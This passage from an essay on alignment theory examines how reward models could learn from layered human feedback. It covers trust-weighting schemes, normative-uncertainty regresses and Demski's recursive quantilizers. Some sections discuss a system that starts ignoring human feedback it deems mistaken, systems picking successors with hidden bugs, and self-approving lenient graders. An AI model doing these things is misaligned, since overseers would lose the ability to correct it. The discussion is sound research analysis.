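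David Sobel argued in 1994 that a person can't judge a way of life properly without knowing what it's like to live it, and that living one life changes how the next one feels. Someone who has lived a hundred lives can no longer experience growing up in a traditional community and knowing nothing else. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that appreciating a life may require a particular character. The traits that would let someone love solitude might prevent her from loving a crowded household, so it's doubtful that any one person could appreciate every kind of life. Someone who could might be so unlike the rest of us that it would be unclear why her opinion should settle what is good for anyone else.

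These objections weaken the theory's account of a whole life more than its account of Lonnie's drink. Lonnie lacks one fact and has a settled aim, to feel better. The founder who has misjudged the size of her market is in a similar position, so a reviewer can safely predict that she would want to know. It is much harder to use idealisation to judge whether she would be better off running a company at all.

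### Choosing between ideal selves

Carlsmith found the ideal-advisor approach attractive but became less satisfied as he tried to specify it. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to build vast arrangements of tiny flowing mirrors, for reasons no human could understand, and tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. If his ideal self's attitudes determine what is valuable for him, he can't check whether this being is wise or has gone mad, because there is no further fact about value for it to get right or wrong.

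Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may see it as brainwashing, but after reading it he'll say it opened his eyes. Carlsmith considers three ways to decide whether an ideal version of the altruist would have read it.

One option is to choose a procedure without consulting the person's attitudes, for instance by giving everyone full information. But information doesn't determine how to resolve a conflict between two things that someone values for their own sake. Adding empathy or calm to the procedure might help, but then whoever designs it has made a value judgement.

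Another option is to use whatever procedure the person currently favours, but people are often as undecided about how to reflect as about everything else. This option also means that nobody can be mistaken about how to reflect, which seems wrong if someone wants to start by making sure he never learns anything new.

That leaves the procedure the person would favour if he were already ideal. This is circular, like using the best voting system to choose a voting system. It doesn't help if a procedure meets its own standard, because even a bad procedure can do that. If someone brainwashed Carlsmith into caring only about paperclips, he would probably approve of the brainwashing because it gave him that goal.

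Adding more checks brings back the regress. Ten copies of Carlsmith could think for a thousand years while ten more copies approve every step, but he sees no reason to stop at ten copies or a thousand years. He allows that different procedures might converge, or at least agree about a lot, since hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats. Where the procedures disagree, he thinks he has to choose, and that his choice partly creates his values rather than discovering them. He treats his imagined ideal selves as advisors he can ignore.

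Partial agreement may be enough for many practical decisions. If every reasonable way of reflecting leads people to reject praise for a doomed business plan, a developer doesn't need to know which way is best. The choice between them matters when careful reflection leads some people to value encouragement more and others candour.

### How much does passing prove?

Self-endorsement is more useful for ruling standards out than for choosing among those that remain. Suppose nine in ten good standards pass this test and six in ten bad ones do. If a standard is equally likely to be good or bad, a pass raises the probability that it is good to 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. Asking raters to apply their standards to their own ratings, using an accurate tally, could therefore find some faults with little effort. The calculation assumes, as realists do, that standards can be good or bad independently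 of who holds them. On Street's view, the same exercise could help a rater work out what she values.

A judge's approval of its own way of judging means less when its training has already favoured its habits. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, for instance, the model that reviewed its own grading came to favour high scores, and a model like that could approve of its own lenient grading at every level.

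Passing also doesn't settle disputes between people whose standards both pass. One group of raters might believe that an advisor's main duty is to keep founders going, and another that it is to tell them the truth. Suppose both groups have seen their own tallies, agree about the facts, and would teach their standard to their children. Each can defend its standard, but only by appealing to values that the other group ranks lower. A developer who trains a reward model on one group's ratings needs another reason for choosing that group, such as what the assistant is for or what its users have agreed to.

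## When do repeated approvals settle, and on what?

If raters endorse one another, a developer can use the endorsements to give trusted raters more weight. But endorsements from trusted raters should presumably count for more too, so each time the weights change, the developer has to recalculate them. The developer can work out mathematically whether the weights eventually settle, and on what values.

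### Three raters

Suppose that raters A, B and C each divide one unit of trust among the three of them, and may keep some for themselves.

| Trust given by | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In each round, every rater passes on her current weight in these proportions, and her new weight is the total she receives. C gets a tenth of A's weight, a tenth of B's and six-tenths of her own. Because the three weights always add up to 1, this simplifies to

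C's new weight = 0.1 + 0.5 × C's old weight

If the raters start with equal weights, C's weight goes from 0.333 to 0.267, then 0.233, then 0.217. Each round halves its distance from 0.2, where it settles, and A and B end up with 0.4 each. The starting weights don't affect the final ones. If C began with all the weight, her weight would fall from 1 to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on towards 0.2.

Suppose the three now score an answer that praises a business plan with a fatal flaw. A and B like the answer and give it 1, while C notices the flaw and correctly gives it 0. The weighted average starts at 0.67 and converges to 0.80, moving further from the right score every round. C loses influence because she passes 40% of her weight to A and B each round, while they each pass only 10% of theirs to her, regardless of who is right about the plan.

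The same arithmetic describes a discussion in which each rater repeatedly replaces her score with an average of all three scores, weighted by how much she trusts each rater. After one round, A and B are at 0.9 and C is at 0.4. Eventually all three are at 0.8, and someone who saw only the final scores would find perfect agreement.

### When is there only one possible result?

A result called the Perron–Frobenius theorem covers tables like this one, with no negative numbers and rows that add up to 1. If the table stays the same from round to round, two conditions guarantee that the weights settle at a single limit from any starting point:

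1. Trust connects everyone, so that a chain of endorsements leads from each rater to every other.
2. The weights can't get stuck in a repeating cycle. If A trusted only B and B trusted only A, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would change places for ever. When trust connects everyone, it's enough that one rater keeps some trust for herself.

The three raters meet both conditions, since every entry in their table is above zero. The first condition would fail if A and B each split their trust equally between themselves and each other, while C trusted only herself. C would then keep her starting weight. With equal starting weights, the flawed answer would get 0.67 permanently, but if a developer started C at 0.9, it would get 0.1. The 60 lovers of praise and 40 lovers of blunt advice who vouch only for their own side would likewise keep their starting shares.

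A little trust between the groups restores the single limit, but small changes in that trust can move the limit a lot. If A and B each give C 1% of their trust and C gives them 1% of hers, C ends up with half the weight. If C gives them 3% instead, she ends up with a quarter, and the score of the flawed answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Convergence is also slow. In the 1% case, the distance to the limit takes about 34 rounds to halve. C's weight moves only from 0.333 to 0.343 in the first three rounds, so a developer who stopped there could easily think the weights had settled.

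### Reserving weight for a tested rater

Suppose the developer also gives the raters some questions with known answers, and C passes. In each round, the developer now sends a quarter of all the weight straight to C and lets the original trust table distribute the rest:

C's new weight = 0.75 × (0.1 + 0.5 × C's old weight) + 0.25

The limit is now 0.24 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.52 for C, and the flawed answer scores 0.48. If the developer accepts answers that score above one half, this one narrowly fails. The reserved share had to be at least about 23% for the answer to fail.

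The check has a stronger effect when the groups don't trust each other at all. A and B then lose a quarter of their weight to C each round and get none of it back, so C ends up with all the weight and the answer scores 0. Any reserved share, however small, would eventually have this effect.

This works only if the test measures the right skill. A might check market figures well and still enjoy flattery. If the test covered only market figures and the reserved quarter went to A, C's weight would fall to 0.12 and the flawed answer would score 0.88, worse than with no check.

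### From file sharing to morality

Engineers have long used this kind of calculation. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents an algorithm for reducing downloads of fake files in networks where anonymous users share files directly. The algorithm gives each user a single trust value based on that user's past uploads. It counts each user's opinions of others in proportion to that user's own trust value, and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. It can also reserve a share of trust for users whom the operators trust in advance, as the developer did for C. The method suits file sharing because people who download a file can often tell whether it is fake.

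"Eigen" refers to an eigenvector, here a set of weights that stays in the same proportions when the table is applied to it. *Eigenmorality* (Aaronson, 2014) uses this idea to define a moral person as one who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. The definition is circular, but so is the idea behind Google's original ranking, that a web page is important if important pages link to it. Aaronson's solution is to give everyone equal credits at the start, let people earn more by cooperating with those who have many, and repeat until the proportions settle.

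His student Tyler Singer-Clark tried this on computer programs playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. He scored the programs' niceness on two scales. "Eigenjesus" runs from 0 to 1 and gives no credit for punishing wrongdoers, while "eigenmoses" runs from −1 to 1 and does. A program that always cooperated ranked first on eigenjesus but below the median on eigenmoses, so choosing a scale meant taking a moral position on punishment.

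The method treats minorities badly. Aaronson imagines that 98% of people are kind to each other and cruel to the other 2%, who are kind among themselves and cruel in return. Both scales rate the majority as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil. For example, on the 0-to-1 scale, if 100 people start with one credit each and count as kind to themselves, each majority member has 98 credits after one round and each minority member has 2. After two rounds, they have 9,604 and 4.

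When A and B trusted only each other, C kept her starting weight because the three raters had a fixed amount of trust to give, and a larger group couldn't create more of it. Aaronson's people have no such limit, so each person in the larger group collects credits from more supporters, and the minority's share shrinks to nothing. Whether the minority keeps any influence therefore depends on whether the total trust each person can give is fixed.

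The computer scientist Luca Trevisan pointed out that the method can't distinguish a crime syndicate that people hate for its crimes from an equally large ethnic minority that they hate for being different. Aaronson thinks recording who turned on whom first, and what they knew at the time, would help. It would help because it adds facts about what happened, which repeating the same calculation does not.

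A character in Rebecca Goldstein's book *Plato at the Googleplex* proposes something even closer to higher-order feedback. He wants millions of people to judge moral questions and one another's judgements, with the most weight going to those whom reliable people consider reliable. Plato gets him to see that choosing between versions of the algorithm already involves moral choices. Aaronson agrees that the method can't be the ultimate basis of morality, but replies that Google doesn't settle what importance ultimately is either, and people still find it useful.

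That's a fair reply, and a developer who trains a reward model may also need only something useful. But one of Aaronson's commenters pointed out that people link to web pages for their own reasons, so the links Google used contain information that its ranking didn't create. In a trust network that exists only to make decisions, people can choose the outcome they want and then declare trust in whoever supports it. Aaronson says he doesn't have a very good answer to this.

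### Agreement between people who usually differ

Community Notes deals with opposing groups differently. Its published algorithm looks for notes that people rate as helpful even though they have usually disagreed about other notes. In simplified form, it fits this formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

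The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from patterns in their ratings, so nobody has to declare their politics. If one side likes a note and the other dislikes it, the last term can explain most of the note's support, and its estimated helpfulness stays low. Suppose 80 raters lean one way and 20 the other. All of the 80 and none of the 20 approve of one note, while 48 of the 80 and 12 of the 20 approve of another. The first note has 80% approval and the second 60%, but the second is the better candidate under this method because it appeals equally to both sides.

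This makes it harder for a large group to win just because its members agree with each other. In the three-rater example, C's objection would matter more if she usually disagreed with A and B. But agreement across a divide is evidence of truth only when the two sides tend to make different mistakes. If both sides like flattery, there is no difference between them for the viewpoint term to capture, and flattery looks helpful. A true note can also fail because one side won't accept it.

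The platform's scoring of raters is circular too, because it scores them against results that their own ratings help produce. The Perron–Frobenius theorem assumes that the trust table doesn't change in response to the weights, and a drift like the one Alimohammadi and colleagues found would violate that assumption.

### One person with several theories

A regress can also arise for one person. A reviewer may be unsure which theory of good advice is right, then unsure how to act under that uncertainty, then unsure whether her way of handling it is right, and so on. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, proves that under certain conditions the values given to each option at successive levels converge on a definite value.

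In one of his examples, an option is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. One theory values options at their average, which gives ½. A more cautious theory takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case, which gives ¼. Someone equally confident in the two theories then treats ½ and ¼ as equally likely values at the next level and applies both theories to them.

| Level | Averaging theory | Cautious theory |
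|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level. The calculation is the same as the one for trust, with theories in place of raters. Under the averaging theory, each theory gets half the weight, while under the cautious theory, the averaging theory gets a quarter and the cautious theory gets three-quarters. In the limit, the cautious theory has two-thirds of the weight, although the person started out equally confident in both.

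Trammell's main theorem makes these assumptions:

1. The person considers finitely many theories, each of which gives a value in every case, and all the values are on one common scale.
2. Small changes in the values that go into a theory cause only small changes in the values that come out.
3. The same theory is correct at every level.
4. When the theories disagree about an option, its value lies strictly between their lowest and highest verdicts.

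He shows that assumptions 2 and 3 are unnecessary if the levels continue beyond all the finite numbers. Mathematicians call such a sequence transfinite and number its steps with ordinals, so there is a further step after steps 1, 2, 3 and so on that takes all of them into account.

Assumption 4 excludes stubborn theories, such as the rule that an option is worth only its worst possible outcome. Suppose an option has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0, and a person is 99% confident in averaging and 1% confident in the worst-case rule. At level k, the averaging theory values the option at 0.99^k, which shrinks towards zero. By level 917 this value is below 0.0001, so a guaranteed 0.0001 looks better. The averaging theory's value falls towards the worst-case value because the worst-case rule is like a rater whom others trust but who trusts none of them. If the person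 also considers a best-case rule, the range of verdicts never shrinks.

Whether repeated approvals settle also depends on the common scale. Trammell discusses an example from the philosopher William MacAskill in which the person rescales the values after every level, and two options trade places indefinitely. Trammell replies that his framework doesn't allow this rescaling, because values at different levels have to share a scale. He admits that people may rarely, if ever, be certain of even these assumptions.

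His theorem shows that uncertainty at every level need not leave a person without guidance. It doesn't guarantee that the guidance is correct, since two people with different confidence in the same theories can converge on different values.

### Deciding how to decide

Thinking takes time, so a person also has to decide how much to think before acting, and how much to think about that decision. The economist Barton Lipman studied this problem in 1991. Suppose someone can take either $100 or a prize worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She has all the information she needs but doesn't know the answer. She could guess, use a calculator or buy a book of algorithms. She may also be unsure how well each method works, which gives her more to investigate.

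Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether the list of options ever becomes complete. Each step adds every available way to investigate the current uncertainties, then any new uncertainty about those methods. A fixed point is a list that this step leaves unchanged.

Going through steps 1, 2, 3 and so on generally isn't enough. Consider a plan that starts with a calculation available at the first level, continues with one that becomes available only at the second, then the third, and so on without end. The plan uses every finite level, so it doesn't belong to any of them. But Lipman proves that a long enough transfinite sequence always reaches a fixed point. He needs few assumptions:

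1. Adding options doesn't change how the person sees the ones she already had.
2. There is a limit, which may be infinite, on how many aspects of her uncertainty a single calculation can draw on.
3. Every point in a plan comes after only finitely many calculations, though a plan may go on without end.

Without some limit like the second, there would always be more possible calculations than the list of uncertainties could cover, so no fixed point would exist. The ordinary sequence is enough under stricter limits, where each calculation has finitely many possible results and uses finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and there is a finite cap on the number of steps in a plan.

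An economist can use this sequence to construct a complete description of the person's choices, but the person doesn't have to work through it herself. Lipman then assumes that she takes the option that looks best to her. Her view of the options may still be badly wrong, and no plan can resolve all the uncertainty about itself. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the complete list. For a developer, it shows that a consistent account of reviewing reviews can exist, but it doesn't provide a procedure for reviewing or a reason to trust the reviewer's perceptions.

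### Voting on how to vote

A panel could also review its own rules. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) call a voting rule self-stable if a group that uses it would never vote to replace it. In their model, a rule is the number of votes needed to make a change, and members choose it before they know how they will vote on any particular change. Each member has a known probability of supporting a change, independent of the others, and cares only about getting her way, equally whether she supports or opposes the change.

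One of their examples fits a panel of five reviewers who vote on whether to strike out a rating. Three of them each have a 50% chance of wanting to strike it out, the fourth has 37.5% and the fifth 18.75%. No rule is self-stable:

| Votes needed to strike out a rating | Reviewers who want to change the rule | Their new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 2 |
| 2 | Fourth and fifth | 3 |
| 3 | First, second and third | 2 |
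| 4 | First to fourth | 3 |
| 5 | All five | 4 |

In every row, enough reviewers want a new rule to adopt it under the current one. The panel therefore ends up switching between requiring two votes and requiring three for as long as it keeps reconsidering. These preferences can be tiny. If exactly two reviewers want to strike out a rating, each of the first three has about a 50.3% chance of being one of them, and so slightly prefers that two votes be enough.

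A group with only one or two types of member always has a self-stable rule. If all members have the same probability of supporting change, simple majority is self-stable, and it is the only such rule when the number of members is odd. With two types, there may be several self-stable rules. In a group of 16 where 5 members almost never support change and 11 almost always do, the rules requiring 6, 12, 13 or 14 votes are all self-stable, but simple majority, which requires 9, is not. Which rule the group ends up with can depend on where it starts, as it did when A and B trusted only each other.

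A separate, stricter rule for changing the rules can prevent endless switching. Barberà and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary decisions is always stable in their model if changing that rule requires unanimity, because at least one member will oppose any change, whether it raises or lowers the threshold. A two-thirds requirement for changes doesn't always work. In the group of 16, the 11 members who favour lowering the threshold are enough to do it.

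In California, the requirement for passing school bonds was easier to change than to meet. Bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but voters could change that requirement by simple majority. In 2000 they lowered it to 55%, with 53.4% in favour.

Unanimity protects a bad rule as much as a good one, and Barberà and Jackson say they aren't trying to show which constitutions are better. Five reviewers who are equally fond of flattery would have no reason to replace majority rule, and could keep using it to approve flattering answers.

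## Can a system learn at every level at once?

A developer could leave every level open to correction instead of giving one panel or one voting rule the final say. People would comment on answers, on how to interpret those comments, and on any mistakes in the interpretation. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes what an AI system would need to learn this way. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should".

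### Learning without a gold standard

Demski's main example is language. Children learn English from people who make mistakes, and nobody can state all its rules. Yet almost everyone learns it, and adults can often spot errors in their own sentences. Texts, grammar books and teachers all provide evidence of correct usage, but any of them can be wrong. Demski wants an AI system to treat human feedback the same way, with no source serving as a gold standard, or accepted truth, for checking the others.

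In a *Review of "Learning Normativity"* (2021), a joint project with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Jérémy objects that language has no single correct usage, since a news report and a novel have to meet different standards. The objection matters for contested advice because raters who disagree about encouragement and candour may be more like a journalist and a novelist, who follow different standards, than like a rater who misreads a business plan, which is something like a spelling mistake.

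One of Demski's requirements is that people can give feedback without claiming certainty. Suppose a system starts with equal probabilities that the praise or the warning is better, and a reviewer gives evidence favouring the warning by 3 to 1. The probability that the warning is better rises to 75%. If later evidence favours the praise by 9 to 1, the odds for the warning become 3 to 9 and its probability falls to 25%. Later evidence can therefore correct a reviewer's mistake.

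But "3 to 1" is still a fixed interpretation of what the reviewer said, and Demski wants the system to revise its interpretations too. It might learn that someone's feedback gets worse just before lunch, or that people who call something "weird" sometimes mean unusual and sometimes mean bad. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study one part of this problem, interpreting feedback from evaluators who hold false beliefs about what an AI system did. For example, a rater may approve of a market forecast because she wrongly believes the system checked its figures. A developer who knows this can treat her approval as evidence that she values checked forecasts. Lang and Forré find that some ambiguity can remain even with a model of the evaluators' beliefs, and they look for ways to avoid relying on one exact model.

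### Why each level needs another

Nobody knows how to write good values down as a formula, so developers have systems learn them. The developer then has to specify how to learn, and *Learning Normativity* describes how this problem moves up a level each time someone hands it to the machine. In the business-plan case, the levels look like this:

| What the system learns | What the developer still has to specify | How the specification can fail |
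|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A formula for good advice | The system exploits gaps in the formula |
| Values, from votes | How votes relate to values | The rule treats a taste for flattery as a wish for good advice |
| How to interpret votes, from reviews | How reviews relate to votes | The rule takes respectable-sounding reviews at face value |
| How to interpret reviews, from comments on them | How comments relate to reviews | The commenters share the reviewers' blind spots |

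More votes can't rescue the second row, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people want.

Demski thinks each added row still helps the developer, because people can give useful feedback about something the developer previously had to guess. Reviewers may be unable to write a rule for interpreting votes, but they can point out votes that the current rule misinterprets. But the last row always contains a rule that nothing can correct, however many rows the developer adds. Demski therefore asks whether a system could learn at every level, with no last row.

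### Sharing lessons between levels

People can comment on only a few levels, so a system with endless levels has to apply what it learns at one level to others. A reviewer's warning that confident prose can hide weak evidence is about answers, but it applies equally to reviews of answers and to comments on those reviews. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), also by Demski, explains why this sharing is critical. If the system is very unsure how to interpret comments on reviews, it can't learn much from the reviews, and so it can't learn much from the votes either.

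People should also be able to object to how a system reached an answer, which Demski calls process-level feedback. Suppose a system correctly warns a founder about a flaw, but only because it has learned that she rates pessimistic answers highly. A comment on the system's reasoning could reveal this problem even though her rating of the answer wouldn't.

Demski concludes that every part of a system that uses such comments must be open to feedback. The obvious design adds an overseer, a separate part that learns which ways of thinking people reject and corrects the rest. But then nothing corrects the overseer, which may be just as faulty as the parts it oversees.

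Ordinary probability theory doesn't show how a system can learn at every level at once. Suppose a system considers three hypotheses about good advice. Two of them, with a probability of 20% each, grew out of the same idea, that users are best served by agreement. The third has a probability of 60%. A reviewer then rejects one of the two related hypotheses. The standard calculation removes it and rescales the others, which raises the other related hypothesis from 20% to 25%, even though the reviewer's objection should have cast doubt on it.

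To learn from such objections, a system would need hypotheses that include claims about which hypotheses are good. How much it endorses a hypothesis could then depend on that same endorsement, and each new observation would have further effects as hypotheses that support one another gain or lose endorsement together. Demski says it is unclear how this should work. One reader suggested that a system could keep a log of its thoughts and have a component that judges the log and modifies the whole system, including the component itself. The reader also noted that the component might accidentally remove its own ability to make further improvements.

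Jérémy doubts that merging the levels ends the regress. If one lesson, such as a preference for simple explanations, applies at every level, something still has to judge how the system applies it. A system that accepts feedback about itself also depends heavily on its starting assumptions, and two such systems might reach different conclusions. He doesn't think this counts against a research agenda, whose purpose is to describe open problems.

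### Optimising gently

Demski's first attempt to meet his requirements builds on the quantilizer, a procedure for finding good options without relying fully on their scores. A safe distribution generates options that are rarely catastrophic, for example by imitating what people do. A value function scores these options, and the quantilizer picks one at random from the top-scoring fraction q.

Take again the reward model that misled best-of-n sampling by giving one in 1,000 answers an absurdly high score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the top tenth, and the wrongly scored answers make up only 1% of that tenth, because 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. In general, if options from the safe distribution are catastrophic with probability c, then

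probability of picking a catastrophe ≤ c/q

A smaller q gives better-scoring options and a weaker guarantee.

Someone still has to supply the safe distribution and the value function. In Demski's recursive quantilizer, other quantilizers choose them. The procedure selects among question-answering systems, which are programs that can answer ordinary questions and also questions about how to choose such programs. Demski revised the design in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), where the ideal version works as follows:

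1. People supply a safe distribution of question-answering systems and a value function that scores systems using human feedback.
2. The procedure ranks systems from this distribution and picks at random from the top fraction q. The systems it picks this way form the first generation.
3. To produce each member of the next generation, it draws two systems independently from the current one. It asks one of them which systems are safe to choose from and asks the other how to score them, then quantilizes with their answers.
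4. It repeats step 3 until another round leaves the mix of systems unchanged.
5. A user asks a system from the final mix an ordinary question, such as whether a business plan is sound.

The final mix is a fixed point, which Demski calls a stationary distribution. The levels have merged in it, because a single system can assess a plan, score assessments of plans and score the scorers. Demski expects feedback on one of these skills to improve the others, since a compact program has to reuse its parts. If people point out that a system discounted too many votes, systems that make this mistake will score lower, and later systems will have an example of how to evaluate a scorer.

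### Good and bad fixed points

A mix that no longer changes can still be terrible. Demski warns that there will be "lots of crazy fixed points", and a simplified model shows why. Suppose that every system is either good or bad, and that a new system is good only if both of the systems that helped to choose it were good. If 99% of the first generation is good, the share falls to 0.99² = 98% in the second generation, 96% in the third and 53% in the seventh. The mix stops changing only when every system is bad. Demski worries about this in his own design, in which one bad enough input to a round spoils the output and nothing automatically repairs the damage.

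Now suppose that three systems help to choose each new one, and that two good ones can outvote a bad one. If a share g of the current generation is good, the share in the next is

3g² − 2g³

A share that starts at 60% rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and on towards 100%, while one that starts at 40% falls to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and on towards zero. Each end state has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. The boundary between the basins here is at 50%. The two end states are equally stable, so a developer who knows only that the mix has stopped changing can't tell which one it has reached.

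Real systems could settle in many more ways. Demski expects many value systems to be as internally consistent as the right one and to have basins of attraction of similar size. For example, if every system in the mix had the values of Gibbard's coherent Caligula, each generation would choose a cruel successor and approve of the choice.

In the original design, harmful systems in the starting distribution could also choose successors that looked innocent but contained subtle bugs. Objections to the final systems would not affect the harmful systems that had chosen them, because those were no longer in the distribution. People could object to the starting systems directly, but the objection wouldn't generalise, because no earlier round had selected those systems and so there was no pattern of selection to correct.

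The revised design lets human feedback shape the first round. The feedback can include examples of people inspecting a system's code and marking it as acceptable or bad, which later systems learn to imitate. This should make hidden bugs harder to pass on, but only as far as people can understand the code they inspect. Demski lists making the code understandable as a separate unsolved problem.

### Risk that grows with each round

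The quantilizer's guarantee weakens when quantilizers choose one another. Suppose the starting distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe (c = 10⁻⁶) and q = 0.1. After one round, the chance is at most c/q = 10⁻⁵. The result of that round then serves as the next safe distribution, so the naive bound grows tenfold each round. It reaches 10⁻⁴ after two rounds and 1 after six, when it no longer guarantees anything because every probability is at most 1.

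In the simplest case, the value function stays the same, so taking the top tenth six times is the same as taking the top millionth. If one option in a million is catastrophic and the value function wrongly ranks it first, that option is the only one left.

Demski suggests the guarantee might survive if each generation got better at recognising catastrophes, so that each round added less risk than the last. If the first round added 10⁻⁵ and every later round added half as much as the one before, the total risk would never exceed 2 × 10⁻⁵. But he has no argument that the systems would improve this quickly.

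It may also be very hard to find a safe distribution to start from. Suppose one candidate system in a billion fits the human feedback closely and has good values, while five in a billion have coherent values that people would find horrifying. To find the good ones, the procedure needs a q of about one in a billion. The bound c/q is then 5, so it again guarantees nothing. The safe distribution would have to exclude nearly all the horrifying systems before the first round, which is most of what the procedure was supposed to do.

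In a comment on his own post, Demski proposed starting with a trusted system and considering only small changes to it. Each change would have to be an improvement by the current system's standards, and the process would stop when it found none. This could work even if good systems are rare, as long as small changes to a good system are rarely disastrous. That assumption seems more plausible, but a small change can have large effects later. For instance, a system might keep its own values but come to prefer successors with the opposite values. Demski had already begun to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point for his agenda.

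### Listening to people and reinterpreting them

The system is supposed to work out what people mean, which sometimes requires it to overrule what they say. But a system that can reinterpret anything people say can also explain away any objection. Demski wants the system to be free to reinterpret, but he also wants what he calls robust listening, which means that people can always correct the system when it goes wrong.

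His solution is to keep all the feedback in one pool and have each generation reinterpret all of it. Suppose the pool contains the 100 votes on the business plan and 30 comments from reviewers who say that tone swayed many of the votes. In the first round, the value function is based on a literal reading of everything, so the votes count in favour of praise and the comments count in favour of systems that discount votes swayed by tone. In the next round, systems chosen partly for that skill discount some of the same 100 votes.

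If the developer later thinks that the systems discount too many votes, she adds a comment to the pool and restarts the process. Her comment shapes the first round, before any system has learned to dismiss comments like hers. The process therefore starts from the literal reading, and the more careful readings determine the final result.

Restarting after every comment would take far too much computation, so in practice a developer would add feedback to a partly trained system. Demski admits that such a system could easily start ignoring feedback on matters where it is confident that people are wrong. He recommends collecting a lot of feedback before letting systems reinterpret much of it, but says it's hard to know how much reinterpretation is safe.

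Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the proposal for a newsletter, thought any such system faces a dilemma. If early feedback affects how the system interprets later feedback, a few bad comments at the start could lock in a bad way of interpreting the rest. If the order doesn't matter, the system can't get better at interpreting feedback over time. Demski answered that restarting avoids the dilemma, because every comment is in the pool from the first round and the interpretation still improves between rounds. Shah wasn't convinced, and the two dropped the point without settling it.

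Demski seems right that restarting makes the order of the comments irrelevant, but the literal reading still comes first. If most comments in the pool are misleading when taken literally, the first round will favour systems that misread people, and later rounds will depend on those systems.

### Can people judge abstract rules?

Shah also doubted that people could supply the feedback the design needs. When people think about abstract rules, he argued, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. A reviewer might agree that raters should ignore tone, and only later see a case where tone matters, such as a founder asking about her plan a week after her business partner's funeral.

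Demski accepted that this is a significant barrier. He replied that the system must be able to accept feedback at any level but need not receive it at every level, since it can generalise from the levels that people comment on. Shah asked what the extra levels were for if they never received feedback, and whether Demski would be content with a system that had only five levels if people turned out to be unable to judge anything above the fifth.

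Demski said it would depend on the reason. If people merely lose track of so many levels, he wants the system to reason as if it had received the feedback they would give with better memories. He warned that the most obvious way to extend people's judgements to higher levels is to copy their confusion about those levels, so people would have to teach the system not to do that. The system could also use what people do at lower levels as evidence, because people usually, though not always, approve of the ways they habitually reason.

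This reply makes the higher levels less demanding for people but harder to check. They now depend on what a reviewer would say with a better memory, and that reviewer is an idealised person, like the fully informed Lonnie. Carlsmith's worry about ideal selves applies too, since different ways of improving someone's memory and reasoning might lead to different verdicts.

More broadly, Shah objected that so many levels may be unnecessary, because a fixed rule for interpreting feedback could be good enough if it allows for error. The usual rule, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. With two options, it becomes the Bradley–Terry formula. Shah added that a system trained with a crude rule can still learn a subtle understanding of what people mean and apply it to every kind of feedback.

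Demski replied that under this rule the best option must be the one people choose most often, which is wrong wherever mistakes are more common than correct choices. The 70 votes for flattery might be such a case. Shah agreed that the rule would fail eventually and said that developers should update it as systems become more capable. Until then, they could let a system act only in approved situations and approve more over time. This requires developers to notice a failure early enough to fix it. Demski thinks they may not, because a system can be more capable than its performance suggests. If Shah is right that they will, a few levels and regular repairs may be enough.

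### Treating feedback as a message

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, responded to *Learning Normativity* with a different way to merge the levels. His system would start from a communication prior, the assumption that someone is trying to tell it something and has chosen their words to do so. Players of the word game Codenames reason like this. The clue "blue" could point to "sky" and "sapphire" or to "sky" and "water", but a player who meant "sky" and "water" might have said "weather", so "sapphire" is the better guess.

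The same reasoning could apply to ratings. Suppose an assessment of a business plan has one of three equally likely faults. It overstates the market, misses a competitor or leaves out a cost. A reviewer can tag it either "flawed" or "overstates the market", and she chooses "flawed". Taken literally, her tag leaves each fault at 33%. But if she would have used the more exact tag 80% of the time when it applied, the probability that the market is the problem falls to

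0.2 / (0.2 + 1 + 1) = 9%

The reviewer might also choose her tags with the system's reasoning in mind, the system might allow for this, and so on. Wentworth replaces this endless series with a fixed point, an interpretation that stays correct when both sides expect it. Many fixed points can exist, just as any code works if both sides know it. Wentworth would start the calculation from the literal meaning, which selects one of them. He also suggests that the system could treat its own source code as a message from its developers, and so recognise a bug as something they didn't mean.

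Demski objected that this design fixes one model of communication in advance, so the system can never revise it. In the example, the result depends on the 80% figure. If the reviewer is in a hurry and always clicks "flawed", her click provides no evidence and the probability that the market is the problem stays at 33%. A system with the wrong model of her would dismiss that possibility too soon. Demski would rather work out how a system could learn at every level, and then teach it about communication as one subject among many.

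Wentworth largely agreed. He said his approach relies on the system moving beyond its initial model of communication, and that there was essentially no theory of how it could. Demski conceded that his design could not recognise feedback as an attempt to communicate. The two proposals therefore have complementary gaps, but neither researcher showed how to combine them.

### A person at every step

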